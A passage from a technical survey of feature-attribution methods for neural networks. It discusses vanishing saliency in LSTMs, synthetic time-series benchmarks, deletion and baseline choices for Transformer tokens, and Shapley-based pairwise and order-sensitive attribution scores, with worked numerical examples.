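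A small gradient at an early step $t$ may be correct. The forget gates that shrink the gradient also shrink whatever step $t$ added to the memory, so the early input may have little effect on the output. A test can show that saliency misses early inputs only if the network has been shown to use them.

### A box hidden in noise

Ismail and colleagues used sequences with 100 steps and 100 features. Every cell (one feature at one step) contained Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. To make a box of cells informative, they added 1 to each cell in the box for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. They placed the box in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30.

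Their main measure is a weighted Jaccard similarity between the saliency scores $R_i$ and the absolute inputs:

$$J=\frac{\sum_i\min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i\max(|x_i|,R_i)}$$

The table shows each network's accuracy, followed by this similarity.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
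| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The plain LSTM had only 53.4% accuracy on the early box, so it had hardly learned the task, and its result there is not evidence against saliency. The middle box is a fairer test. The LSTM classified 98.6% of those sequences correctly, so it must have retained information about the box through the 30 steps of noise that followed, yet the similarity was still zero.

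However, the similarity depends on the size of the scores as well as their location. Saliency that marked exactly the right cells with tiny values would also score about zero. The second measure has the same weakness. It is the total absolute difference between the heatmap and a map with 1 in the box and 0 elsewhere, divided by the number of cells in the box. A blank heatmap scores 1, the plain LSTM scores 1.003 on the middle box, and input-cell attention scores 0.891, so even the best network in the table is only about 11% better than a blank heatmap.

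Input-cell attention is the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose. Instead of the current input alone, each step of the LSTM receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far:

$$M_t=A_tX_t,\qquad A_t=\text{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\big)$$

$X_t$ holds the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ holds weights that sum to one. The last step can therefore attend to the first input directly, which gives the gradient a path that avoids the forget gates in between. When the researchers limited attention to the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still faded out.

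This remedy changes the network, so it can't be used to explain an already trained LSTM. A short path from early steps to the result isn't always enough, either. Max pooling, which takes each unit's largest output over all steps, also provides one, but its similarity was at most 0.002 for these three boxes. Adding input-cell attention to max pooling raised the similarity to only 0.015 for the middle box and 0.011 for the late one.

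Brain scans provide better evidence that saliency scores can be too low for information an LSTM uses. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify the task a person was performing in a scanner, using recordings that included a rest period after the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency scores fell in that period. Removing the cells with those scores lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells marked by the input-cell attention network lowered it by 6%.

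### Seventy datasets with known cells

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built a larger benchmark in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. It combined ten layouts of informative cells with seven kinds of background series, including Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. Each sequence had 50 features and 50 time steps, and the informative cells were shifted by +1 or −1.

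Four layouts had large or small boxes, either fixed in the middle or varying in position between sequences. Four had rare signals, which filled less than 5% of the cells and were limited to either a few time steps or a few features. In the last two, the class depended on the position of the signal instead of its sign.

For the benchmark, Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a Transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. They tested ten attribution methods, including saliency, IG, occlusion, Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP, Shapley value sampling and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. As a random control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

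For each share $d$ of the total score, the benchmark takes the smallest set $H_d$ of top-scoring cells that holds that share. If $I$ is the set of informative cells, the weighted precision and recall are

$$P(d)=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap I}R}{\sum_{H_d}R},\qquad \text{Rec}(d)=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap I}R}{\sum_{I}R}$$

Ismail and colleagues plotted both for a range of $d$ and reported the areas under the curves. They used scores instead of counts because saliency falls roughly exponentially with rank, so cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores.

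The recall area is hard to interpret, because these definitions imply that

$$\text{Rec}(d)=\frac{d\,P(d)}{P(1)}$$

If all of the score falls on informative cells, precision is always 1, recall equals $d$, and the area under the recall curve is 0.5. A random ranking also has an expected area of about 0.5, because its precision doesn't depend on $d$ either. If the score is split equally between informative cells and noise, and the informative cells are ranked first, the area is 0.75. A worse explanation can therefore have a higher recall area, so precision is the more useful of the two measures.

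The benchmark also includes a deletion test, which replaces the cells in $H_d$ with fresh values from the background series. Uninformative cells contain such values in training, so this avoids the unfamiliar inputs that blank cells would create.

### What the benchmark found

Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method, and no method was clearly best. In the deletion test on the LSTM, the attribution methods' curves were hardly distinguishable from the random control's. On the TCN, accuracy fell fastest with saliency and SmoothGrad. But in most cases the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was a poor sign that a method had located the right inputs.

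Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features. If one cell in a step had a high score, almost all the others in that step did too, whether or not they were informative.

Ismail and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One likely contributor is that an LSTM uses the same input weights at every step. If $W$ stacks the input weights of the three gates and the candidate, and $\delta_t$ holds the gradients just before their activation functions, then

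$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=W^{\top}\delta_t$$

A large $\delta_t$ raises the score of every feature whose weights are not close to zero, and training may leave small random weights on features that carry only noise. This fits the finding that an ordinary image network, whose first layer reads small patches, located the right cells when the researchers treated the series as a picture. The TCN also gave clear heatmaps when they rearranged images into a single feature with many steps, so there were no other features to mix up.

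A network also need not use all the informative cells, which is a common weakness of planted cues. With Gaussian noise and a fixed box, the sum of $n$ informative cells has a mean of $\pm n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. A network that classifies by the sign of this sum alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Three cells are enough for 95.8% accuracy. In the large boxes, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells are informative, so a network could pass the accuracy threshold using only a tiny fraction of the informative cells.

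This redundancy may explain some of the missed cells, but not the high scores on features that contain only noise. An accurate method gives such features high scores only if the network is sensitive to them, for example because of leftover weights, and in that case the high scores reflect a flaw in the network.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods were better at finding times than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed handling the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works on top of any attribution method $R$:

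1. Set all features at step $t$ to zero, recompute the scores, and add up the absolute changes to get $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.
2. If $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$ exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero within that step and measure the change in the same way to get $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$.
3. Multiply the two to get the cell's final score.

The benchmark gives numerical results for the TCN. Higher precision is better, and so is a lower area under the accuracy curve in the deletion test.

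| Method | Middle box: precision | Accuracy area | Moving box: precision | Accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.328 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 95.35 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 92.90 |
| TSR with saliency | 0.381 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 84.00 |

TSR improved every measure. The area under the combined precision–recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving one. These gains are modest. If more than 35% of the cells are informative, a precision of 0.381 is at best slightly better than chance, and 0.326 is worse than chance.

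TSR also requires a lot of computation. With 50 features and 50 steps, it recomputes the scores up to 2,550 times, or 300 times if the threshold excludes 90% of the steps. A faster variant blanks each step and each feature only once, which takes 100 recomputations, but it cannot detect a feature that matters only at certain times.

TSR can also make correct scores wrong. In a weighted sum, blanking a cell never changes saliency, so TSR gives every cell a score of zero. With IG and a zero baseline, TSR multiplies the size of each correct score by the total size of the scores in its time step. Two cells that each contribute 1 would score 1 and 10 if the totals for their time steps were 1 and 10. TSR scores may help locate a signal, but they don't measure contributions and need not add up to the change in output.

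### A baseline halfway between the classes

In the eight layouts where the sign of the shift determines the class, a baseline of zero is halfway between the two classes if the background series has a mean of zero. Suppose a network adds up the informative cells with a weight of $w$ and uses the sum as evidence for the positive class and its negative as evidence for the negative class. With a zero baseline, IG gives an informative cell an average score of $w$ for the correct class, whether that class is positive or negative.

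With a baseline of −1 in the informative cells, the average would be $2w$ for positive sequences and 0 for negative ones, although the network uses the same cells in the same way for both. The zero baseline therefore favours IG, ablation, Shapley sampling and any other method that uses it. It also favours TSR, which blanks with zeros, but not saliency.

This makes the poor results more informative, since a badly placed baseline can't explain them. But the benchmark can't show whether a zero baseline is better than the mean of the data, because the two are the same when the classes are balanced.

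### A test on which Shapley sampling and IG did well

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues object that a network can solve the box tasks by averaging cells, without learning how a series changes over time. They also object to the assumption that a network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. In their own synthetic task, the class depends on the frequencies of sine waves, and the network has to use at least two features.

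Their main measure is another deletion test. It replaces cells with random noise, starting with those that have the highest positive scores, and records the normalized drop in the predicted class's probability. The table shows the area under the curve of these drops, where higher is better.

| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
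| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| IG | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random control | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first on all three networks. IG was second on the LSTM and close behind the leaders on the Transformer. Kernel SHAP did worse than random on two of the three networks, probably because of estimation error, as in *XAI-Units*.

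An earlier version of the paper also tested plain saliency. It used networks that classified time series from five chaotic systems, with shuffled time steps as the replacement. On the Transformer, saliency averaged 0.228, not far above the random control's 0.178, while Shapley sampling reached 0.624 and IG 0.599. On the bidirectional LSTM, saliency averaged 0.431, much closer to the best method's 0.472.

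### Why the two benchmarks differ

The difference in measures is important. Turbé and colleagues know where the signal is, but they don't use its location to rank the methods. A method scores well if removing the cells it selects lowers the output, whether or not those cells contain the planted signal. In the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, steep falls often went with poor precision, so a score of 0.943 doesn't establish that Shapley sampling located the sine waves.

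Turbé and colleagues also trained their networks differently, replacing up to 80% of each training series with noise, in blocks of one to seven steps, so that inputs in the deletion test would resemble the training data. This may have helped the attribution methods too. Shapley sampling evaluates a network on inputs with many missing cells, and a network trained on series with gaps should give more reliable outputs for such inputs. However, the methods filled gaps with the average value at each time step, not with noise, so their inputs only partly resembled the training data.

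*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) shows that corrupting training inputs can change attribution scores. The procedure replaces low-gradient input values with random ones and penalizes the network if its output changes. This raised the precision and recall of saliency on time series and reduced vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. A method's benchmark score can therefore depend on how researchers trained the network.

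The data may also have suited IG. If the phases of the sine waves vary between samples, their average is close to a flat line. The path from a flat line to a wave changes the wave's height but not its frequency, so the information that determines the class is present all along the path. In the box task, the path weakens the class signal itself.

Despite these differences, recurrent networks were hard to explain in both benchmarks. In Turbé and colleagues' benchmark, the best method scored 0.554 on the bidirectional LSTM and 0.943 on the Transformer. However, these scores don't measure attribution quality alone, because an output can also fall slowly if the network has spread its evidence over many cells.

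Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of a score is meaningful. If a set of cells holds 30% of the total positive score, they expect removing it to cause 30% of the fall caused by removing all positively scored cells. No method followed this rule on any network, and they conclude that scores work more like a ranking. But the rule assumes that contributions add up. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½, yet removing either element causes the entire fall. A departure from the rule may therefore reflect an interaction in the network rather than a wrong score.

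*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) uses the same kind of curve but also examines how the falls are distributed across individual sequences. Two methods with the same average could differ greatly in how often they fail.

### Different results for different classes

Measured attribution quality can also depend on the predicted class, even when the location of the signal is known. Suppose every sequence contains a bump at the same place, with a height of 2 in the strong class and 1 in the weak class. A network computes the probability of the strong class as $\sigma(4(s-1.5))$, where $s$ is the height, so it gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 in both cases.

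In a sequence from the strong class, replacing the bump with zeros lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 0.002. In a sequence from the weak class, the same replacement raises the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 0.998, because having no bump looks even more like the weak class than having a weak bump. A deletion test would therefore rate the true location as a good explanation for the strong class and a bad one for the weak class.

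The baseline has the same effect on the attribution scores. With a zero baseline, IG gives the bump a total score of 0.88 for the strong class and −0.12 for the weak class, so a measure that includes only positive scores would miss the weak bump. With a baseline height of 1.5, halfway between the classes, both totals are 0.38. The box tasks of Ismail and colleagues have this symmetry built in, so the problem can't appear in them.

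Such differences also occur in experiments on trained networks. The researchers created eight single-feature datasets, each with a signal in a known stretch of time. The signal was a change in level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend, and the classes differed in the signal's height or length. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and tested saliency, IG and occlusion. Precision and recall against the known location were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while scores on a deletion test were better for class 0 in six.

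On ResNet, for example, when the sine waves differed in length, saliency located them better for class 1 than for class 0, with precision–recall scores of 0.36 and 0.26. But the deletion test, with noise as the replacement, gave class 0 a score of 0.44 and class 1 a score close to zero. Across the datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

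The replacement value also affected the gap between the classes. For IG on InceptionTime, with trends that differed in height, replacing the cells with noise gave deletion scores of 0.18 for class 0 and 0.33 for class 1. Replacing them with zeros gave scores of about 0 and 0.72.

These results don't show that the measure based on the known location is always correct. A method does best on this measure by giving high scores to the whole signal, but a network that distinguishes signals by their length might rely only on the point where each one ends. An accurate method would then give a high score to that point and not to the rest of the signal.

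## Removing a token from a Transformer

The Transformers in the time-series tests took numbers as input, so researchers could fill a missing cell with an average or with noise, but a word has no obvious neutral value. Removing one token can also change the attention weight of every other token, because the weights sum to one.

### Ways to make a token absent

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compare five ways of removing a token: zeroing its embedding, replacing it with a mask token, blocking attention to it, deleting it, and averaging the output over possible replacement words. Other researchers use a padding token or the mean embedding. The table shows how the main options affect one attention layer, where the token has weight $\alpha_i$.

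| Method | Weight of the absent token | Weights of the other tokens | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Positive | Depend on the blank's key | Same |
| Padding or mask token | Positive | Depend on the new token's key | Same |
| Attention mask before the softmax | 0 | Multiplied by 1/(1 − αᵢ) | Same |
| Attention weight set to 0 after the softmax | 0 | Same, so the sum falls below 1 | Same |
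| Deletion | 0 | Multiplied by 1/(1 − αᵢ), apart from position effects | One step earlier |

A token with a zero embedding can attract a lot of attention. In a layer without biases or position vectors, its key is zero, so its attention score is 0, and the exponential of that is 1. If three other tokens have scores of −2, their exponentials are only 0.135 each, and the zeroed token gets 71% of the attention. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) objects that zeroing assumes the zero vector carries no information, and learns a replacement vector instead. Zeroing does allow partial removal, however. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies embeddings by numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 0 is the same as using a mask token with a zero vector.

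The term "attention mask" can be ambiguous. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) defines it as setting the removed tokens' attention weights to 0, which fits two rows of the table. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) zeroes whole columns of the attention matrix, which has a different effect from masking before the softmax unless the program then rescales the remaining weights.

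### Blanks that the network never saw

The language model BERT first learns by guessing masked words, but its inputs usually contain no mask tokens when researchers later train it as a classifier. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, for which the training data contain no right answer. The model's output then depends largely on the random initial weights and the training settings, yet every attribution score uses that output. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) excludes the mask token for a similar reason and averages over replacement words. In its examples, zeroing gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to".

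*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) takes the opposite view, that using a mask token avoids giving large language models unfamiliar inputs. This is doubtful, because most of these models learn by predicting the next token in text that contains no mask tokens.

To remedy this, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This made the networks much more robust to token removal, and test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. However, like input-cell attention, it changes the network being explained.

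In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) apply a linear correction to the network's outputs without changing the network. They fit the correction so that predictions from incomplete inputs match those from complete ones. They measure bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of predicted classes after and before removal, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The correction reduced this bias on medical images, tables and questions, including questions given to the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

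However, the measure also counts correct changes in a network's answers as bias. Suppose a network detects the letter a, and half of the strings contain exactly one a while the rest contain none. Removing each letter with probability ½ should lower the share of positive answers from 50% to 25%, so even a perfect network would have a bias of 0.13.

### One layer with equal weights

Even without unfamiliar inputs, the way of removing a token changes its score. Take one attention layer that gives $n$ tokens equal weights, so that its output is the mean of their values:

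$$F=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n v_j$$

Setting $v_i$ to zero while the token keeps its weight lowers the output by $v_i/n$. Deleting the token leaves the mean of the other values, which gives a score of

$$F-\frac{nF-v_i}{n-1}=\frac{v_i-F}{n-1}$$

An attention mask before the softmax gives the same result. For the Shapley value with deletion, assume that the empty sequence has an output of 0. A token that arrives first adds $v_i$, and a token that arrives later moves the mean towards its own value. Averaging over all orders gives

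$$\phi_i=\frac{v_i}{n}+(H_n-1)\,\frac{v_i-F}{n-1},\qquad H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$$

The table shows the scores for values of (1, 2, 6).

| Method | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | (0.33, 0.67, 2) | 3 |
| Token deleted | (−1, −0.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| Shapley value with deletion | (−0.5, 0.25, 3.25) | 3 |

All three rows correlate perfectly with each other because each score is a linear function of $v_i$, but the signs differ. Deleting the token with value 1 raises the mean from 3 to 4, so its deletion score is negative even though its value is positive. The order by absolute size also differs, with the second token ranking above the first under zeroing but below it under deletion. Taking absolute values lowers the correlation between the first two rows from 1 to 0.76. If all the values equal $c$, every token scores zero under deletion and $c/n$ under zeroing.

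Deleting a token from this layer is equivalent to replacing $v_i$ with the mean of the other values, so deletion still involves a choice of baseline. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of removing tokens in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B and favours attention masking, on the grounds that replacements introduce other signals, such as black pixels, whereas masking excludes the token entirely. Masking does exclude the token, but it also redistributes its attention weight to the remaining tokens.

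### Pooling across sequences

The implicit baseline changes from sequence to sequence, so pooling sequences lowers the correlation between deletion and zeroing scores. A second sequence with values (11, 12, 16) has the same deletion scores as the first, (−1, −0.5, 1.5), but its zeroing scores are (3.67, 4, 5.33). The two methods correlate perfectly within each sequence, but the correlation over all six tokens is only 0.40.

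More generally, suppose each value is the sum of a part shared by the whole sequence, with variance $\tau^2$, and an independent part for each token, with variance $\sigma^2$. For sequences of equal length, the pooled correlation between zeroing and deletion is

$$r=\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With ten tokens, the correlation is 0.95 if there is no shared part and 0.67 if both parts have the same variance. A shared part is likely in film reviews, where most of the opinion words in a review express the same sentiment. The same formula applies to a single position across sequences, but in the weighted sum a fixed baseline had no effect on the correlation across sequences.

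### Can a Transformer add up its tokens?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a Transformer cannot compute

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^n w(t_i)$$

for sequences of every length, except in trivial cases. Their proof repeats one token $k$ times. All copies have the same key and value, so each gets a weight of $1/k$, and their weighted sum is the same for every $k$. The output therefore stays constant, whereas an additive function would change by $w$ with each copy. The argument extends to any number of layers because all positions still hold identical vectors after each one.

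The proof leaves out position vectors and treats CLS, the special token that BERT puts before the text, as an ordinary token. It also requires the input length to vary. At a fixed length $n$, the layer with equal weights is additive, since its output is the sum of the terms $v_i/n$. A zero or mask-token baseline keeps the length fixed, so the theorem doesn't rule out additive scores with those baselines.

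A CLS token can also supply the missing information about length. Give each word the value vector $(w(t_i),0)$ and CLS the vector $(0,1)$. With equal attention over $n$ words and CLS, the layer's output is

$$\Big(\frac{\sum_i w(t_i)}{n+1},\ \frac{1}{n+1}\Big)$$

Dividing the first number by the second gives the sum, and a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate this division for sequences up to any chosen maximum length. This needs only those two numbers, which counters Leemann and colleagues' argument that a realistic network could not undo the softmax for the huge number of possible sequences. Training may still fail to find this construction.

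The researchers generated sequences from ten words with known weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The sum of the weights set the log odds of a positive label. They tested the networks on repetitions of "perfect", where the log odds should rise by 1.5 with each repetition. Fully connected networks came close to this straight line, while the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 stayed almost constant. These inputs were unfamiliar, since training sequences averaged 15 words and only one word in 20 was "perfect".

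Kernel SHAP gave each "perfect" a score above 1.5 in short sequences and below 1.5 in long ones. If the output is a constant $c$ and the empty input gives 0, the correct Shapley value for each of $n$ tokens is $c/n$, which also falls as sequences get longer. The scores therefore seem accurate for the networks, which had not learned the rule behind the data.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

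$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp s(t_i)}{\sum_j\exp s(t_j)}$$

In SLALOM, a token's value is the model's output for that token alone, and its importance determines its weight among other tokens. For example, a four-layer BERT gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model that fits the first four outputs, even with separate weights for each position, predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", while SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05.

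The researchers compared the two kinds of model on ordinary sequences from the ten-word dataset by fitting both to the networks' outputs. The table shows the mean squared error in log odds.

| Network | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.446 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.257 | 0.203 |

SLALOM had a lower error for all 12 networks tested, though the advantage was small for some versions of GPT-2. An additive model with a weight for every word and position did worse than the plain linear model. The additive model includes the linear model as a special case, so its extra error must come from the penalized regression used to fit it.

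In a second test, the data followed a SLALOM formula. The fitted scores closely matched the known values and importances, with a mean squared error of at most 0.017. This shows that training and fitting can recover such a function, but not that networks trained on natural text have this form.

To rank tokens by a single number, Leemann and colleagues fade token $i$ out slightly and compute the derivative, $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$. They then drop $F$ and rank by $\alpha_iv_i$, reasoning that $F$ is the same for all tokens. But $F$ is subtracted before the multiplication by $\alpha_i$, so dropping it can change the order. With weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and values (2, 4, 0), the output $F$ is 2. The derivatives are (0, 0.4, −0.4), while the simplified scores are (1.2, 0.8, 0). The simplified scores measure the effect of setting a token's value to zero rather than removing the token.

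On real reviews, SLALOM predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70% less error than the next best method. The version of SLALOM used in this test was fitted to the effects of similar deletions, which probably helped. In a test that used only the ranking of tokens, SLALOM's simplified scores and SHAP tied on average.

### Separating a token from its position

Deleting a token also moves the later tokens, so a single score can mix the effect of a word with the effect of its position. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) splits each of the $n$ tokens into an occurrence element and an order element, and computes Shapley values for all $2n$ elements. A random symbol replaces a missing occurrence, and tokens with missing order elements swap positions at random. The other tokens keep their exact positions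 in the absolute version, while in the relative version they can shift but must stay in the same order.

Lu and Datta trained LSTMs and Transformers on sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200. The networks had to detect a duplicate at the start, two adjacent duplicates, or a duplicate anywhere, and all reached at least 98% accuracy. The test sequences, such as 11234567, began with a duplicate. The first two symbols matter in all three tasks, but their order elements matter only in the first two tasks. The table shows the average correlation between the attribution scores and this ground truth for Transformers.

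| Method | All 16 elements | 8 occurrence elements |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive Shapley, absolute | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Order-sensitive Shapley, relative | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Saliency | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| IG, zero position baseline | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| IG, shuffled position baseline | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The Shapley results for LSTMs were within 0.01 of these. The figure of 0.76 follows almost entirely from the definition of ordinary Shapley values. They give ½ to each of the first two symbols and have no order scores, which count as zeros. In the first two tasks, the ground truth marks four of the 16 elements, so the correlation is $\sqrt{3/7}\approx0.65$. In the third task it is 1, so the average over the three tasks is 0.77.

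The comparison with IG is less fair, because IG used a zero baseline for the symbols while the Shapley methods used random symbols. The zero baseline makes all eight symbols identical. If a network treats them as duplicates, its output is about the same at the baseline as at the input, so the IG scores must sum to about zero. The scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.61. Random symbols would have been a better baseline for testing IG.

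Lu and Datta also examined BERT models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The original model often wrongly predicted that "The lawyers visited the doctors" follows from "The doctors visited the lawyers". Training on extra reversed sentences lowered the total occurrence score from 1.01 to 0.36, but the total order score barely changed, from −0.60 to −0.58. This suggested that the model had come to rely less on shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, without learning more about order. Consistent with this, the retrained model's accuracy on pairs of identical sentences was only 64%, compared with 100% for the original.

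*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) moves a token through every position, shuffles the other tokens and computes the token's Shapley value each time. The average of these scores over positions is the token's value importance, and the slope of a line fitted to them is its position importance.

Hill and colleagues' toy example is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3, but only if it comes after the bag, and gloves have value only as a left-right pair. In its actual order the sequence is worth 0, and all the ordinary Shapley values are 0 too. If the sequence is shuffled and a hat lands at position $\ell$, the bag comes before it with probability $(\ell-1)/5$, and the hat and bag share the credit equally. The hat's score is therefore $0.3(\ell-1)$, with an average of 0.75 and a slope of 0.3. The bag's average is 2.25 and its slope is −0.9. (The paper's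 text at one point assigns the negative slope to the hats.) The averages for all the items sum to 4.5, which is the mean worth of a shuffled sequence, not the 0 of the actual one. OrdShap therefore measures contributions across possible orderings and doesn't explain how the actual output arose.

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on 200 synthetic sequences of ten tokens drawn from seven types. The true function was either a sum of token values, some of which depended on position, or the sigmoid of that sum. OrdShap separated all seven types by value and position, and ordinary attribution methods did not. But these functions were formulas rather than trained Transformers. For the plain sum, an ordinary Shapley value is also correct for the position a token occupies. If the token's value changes linearly with position, fitting a line to those scores across sequences would recover both the value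 and the effect of position.

Lu and Datta separated the two effects in 2022, using a different definition of position importance from the one in OrdShap. Hill and colleagues later described OrdShap as the first method to do this, as far as they knew.

### Four baselines for IG on text

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and mean embeddings as baselines for IG in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their network, based on the BERT-like model RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. Unlike tests that plant cues in BERT, their test had no ground truth. They measured how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words and when they kept only those words.

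The baseline made little difference on four datasets, though the mask token was consistently slightly worse than the others. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output there was usually closest to zero. The scores then sum approximately to the output for the actual input, which makes them easier to read but not more accurate, since IG satisfies completeness with any baseline.

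The four baselines may have given quite different scores despite the small difference, because both measures depend only on how words rank by absolute score. In the layer with values (1, 2, 6), zeroing and deletion both rank the third token first, so removing the top token has the same effect for either set of scores. But each of the other two tokens has a positive score under one method and a negative score under the other.

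## Eight baselines compared on formal languages

Aghababaei and colleagues had no ground truth, so they could not tell which of their four baselines gave the most accurate scores. Jumelet and Zuidema compared eight baselines on artificial languages with known rules. They used grey-box LSTMs and Transformers with one layer and 20 hidden units. These models classified every training and test string correctly as well-formed or corrupted. Their tables cover one LSTM per language, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. They report that Transformers behaved similarly but give no figures.

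### Why the test uses pairs of symbols

In the simplest language, the identity-rule language, the first two symbols of a string must be the same and the rest are random. With the symbols a, b and c, the string aabcb is well-formed and cabcb is not. Neither of the first two symbols alone shows whether a string is well-formed.

Scores for single symbols can miss this relation completely. Suppose a network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, and an input starts with aa while its baseline starts with bb. Replacing one b with an a breaks the match and lowers the output from 1 to 0, and replacing the other b restores it. Each a lowers the output in one order and raises it in the other, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is zero. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore tested methods that score pairs of symbols.

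Most of these methods build on the second difference, which measures how far the joint effect of two elements differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

For aa with the baseline bb, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. It is zero for any pair that includes a later symbol, because the later symbols never change the output.

### The pairwise methods

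The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over all sets $S$ of other elements:

$$\Gamma_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

The Shapley–Taylor index uses the weights $\frac{2}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$ instead, which favour small sets. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each pair scores ½ on the first index and ⅓ on the second. The three scores of ⅓ add up to the change in output, because the Shapley–Taylor index satisfies a form of completeness.

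Group ablation extends occlusion to two elements. It replaces both with their baseline values and records the change:

$$\Gamma_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced, has two stages. It first finds elements that interact and groups them into sets. It then scores each set $I$ by inserting it into the baseline:

$$\Gamma_I=f(x_I,x'_{\bar I})-f(x')$$

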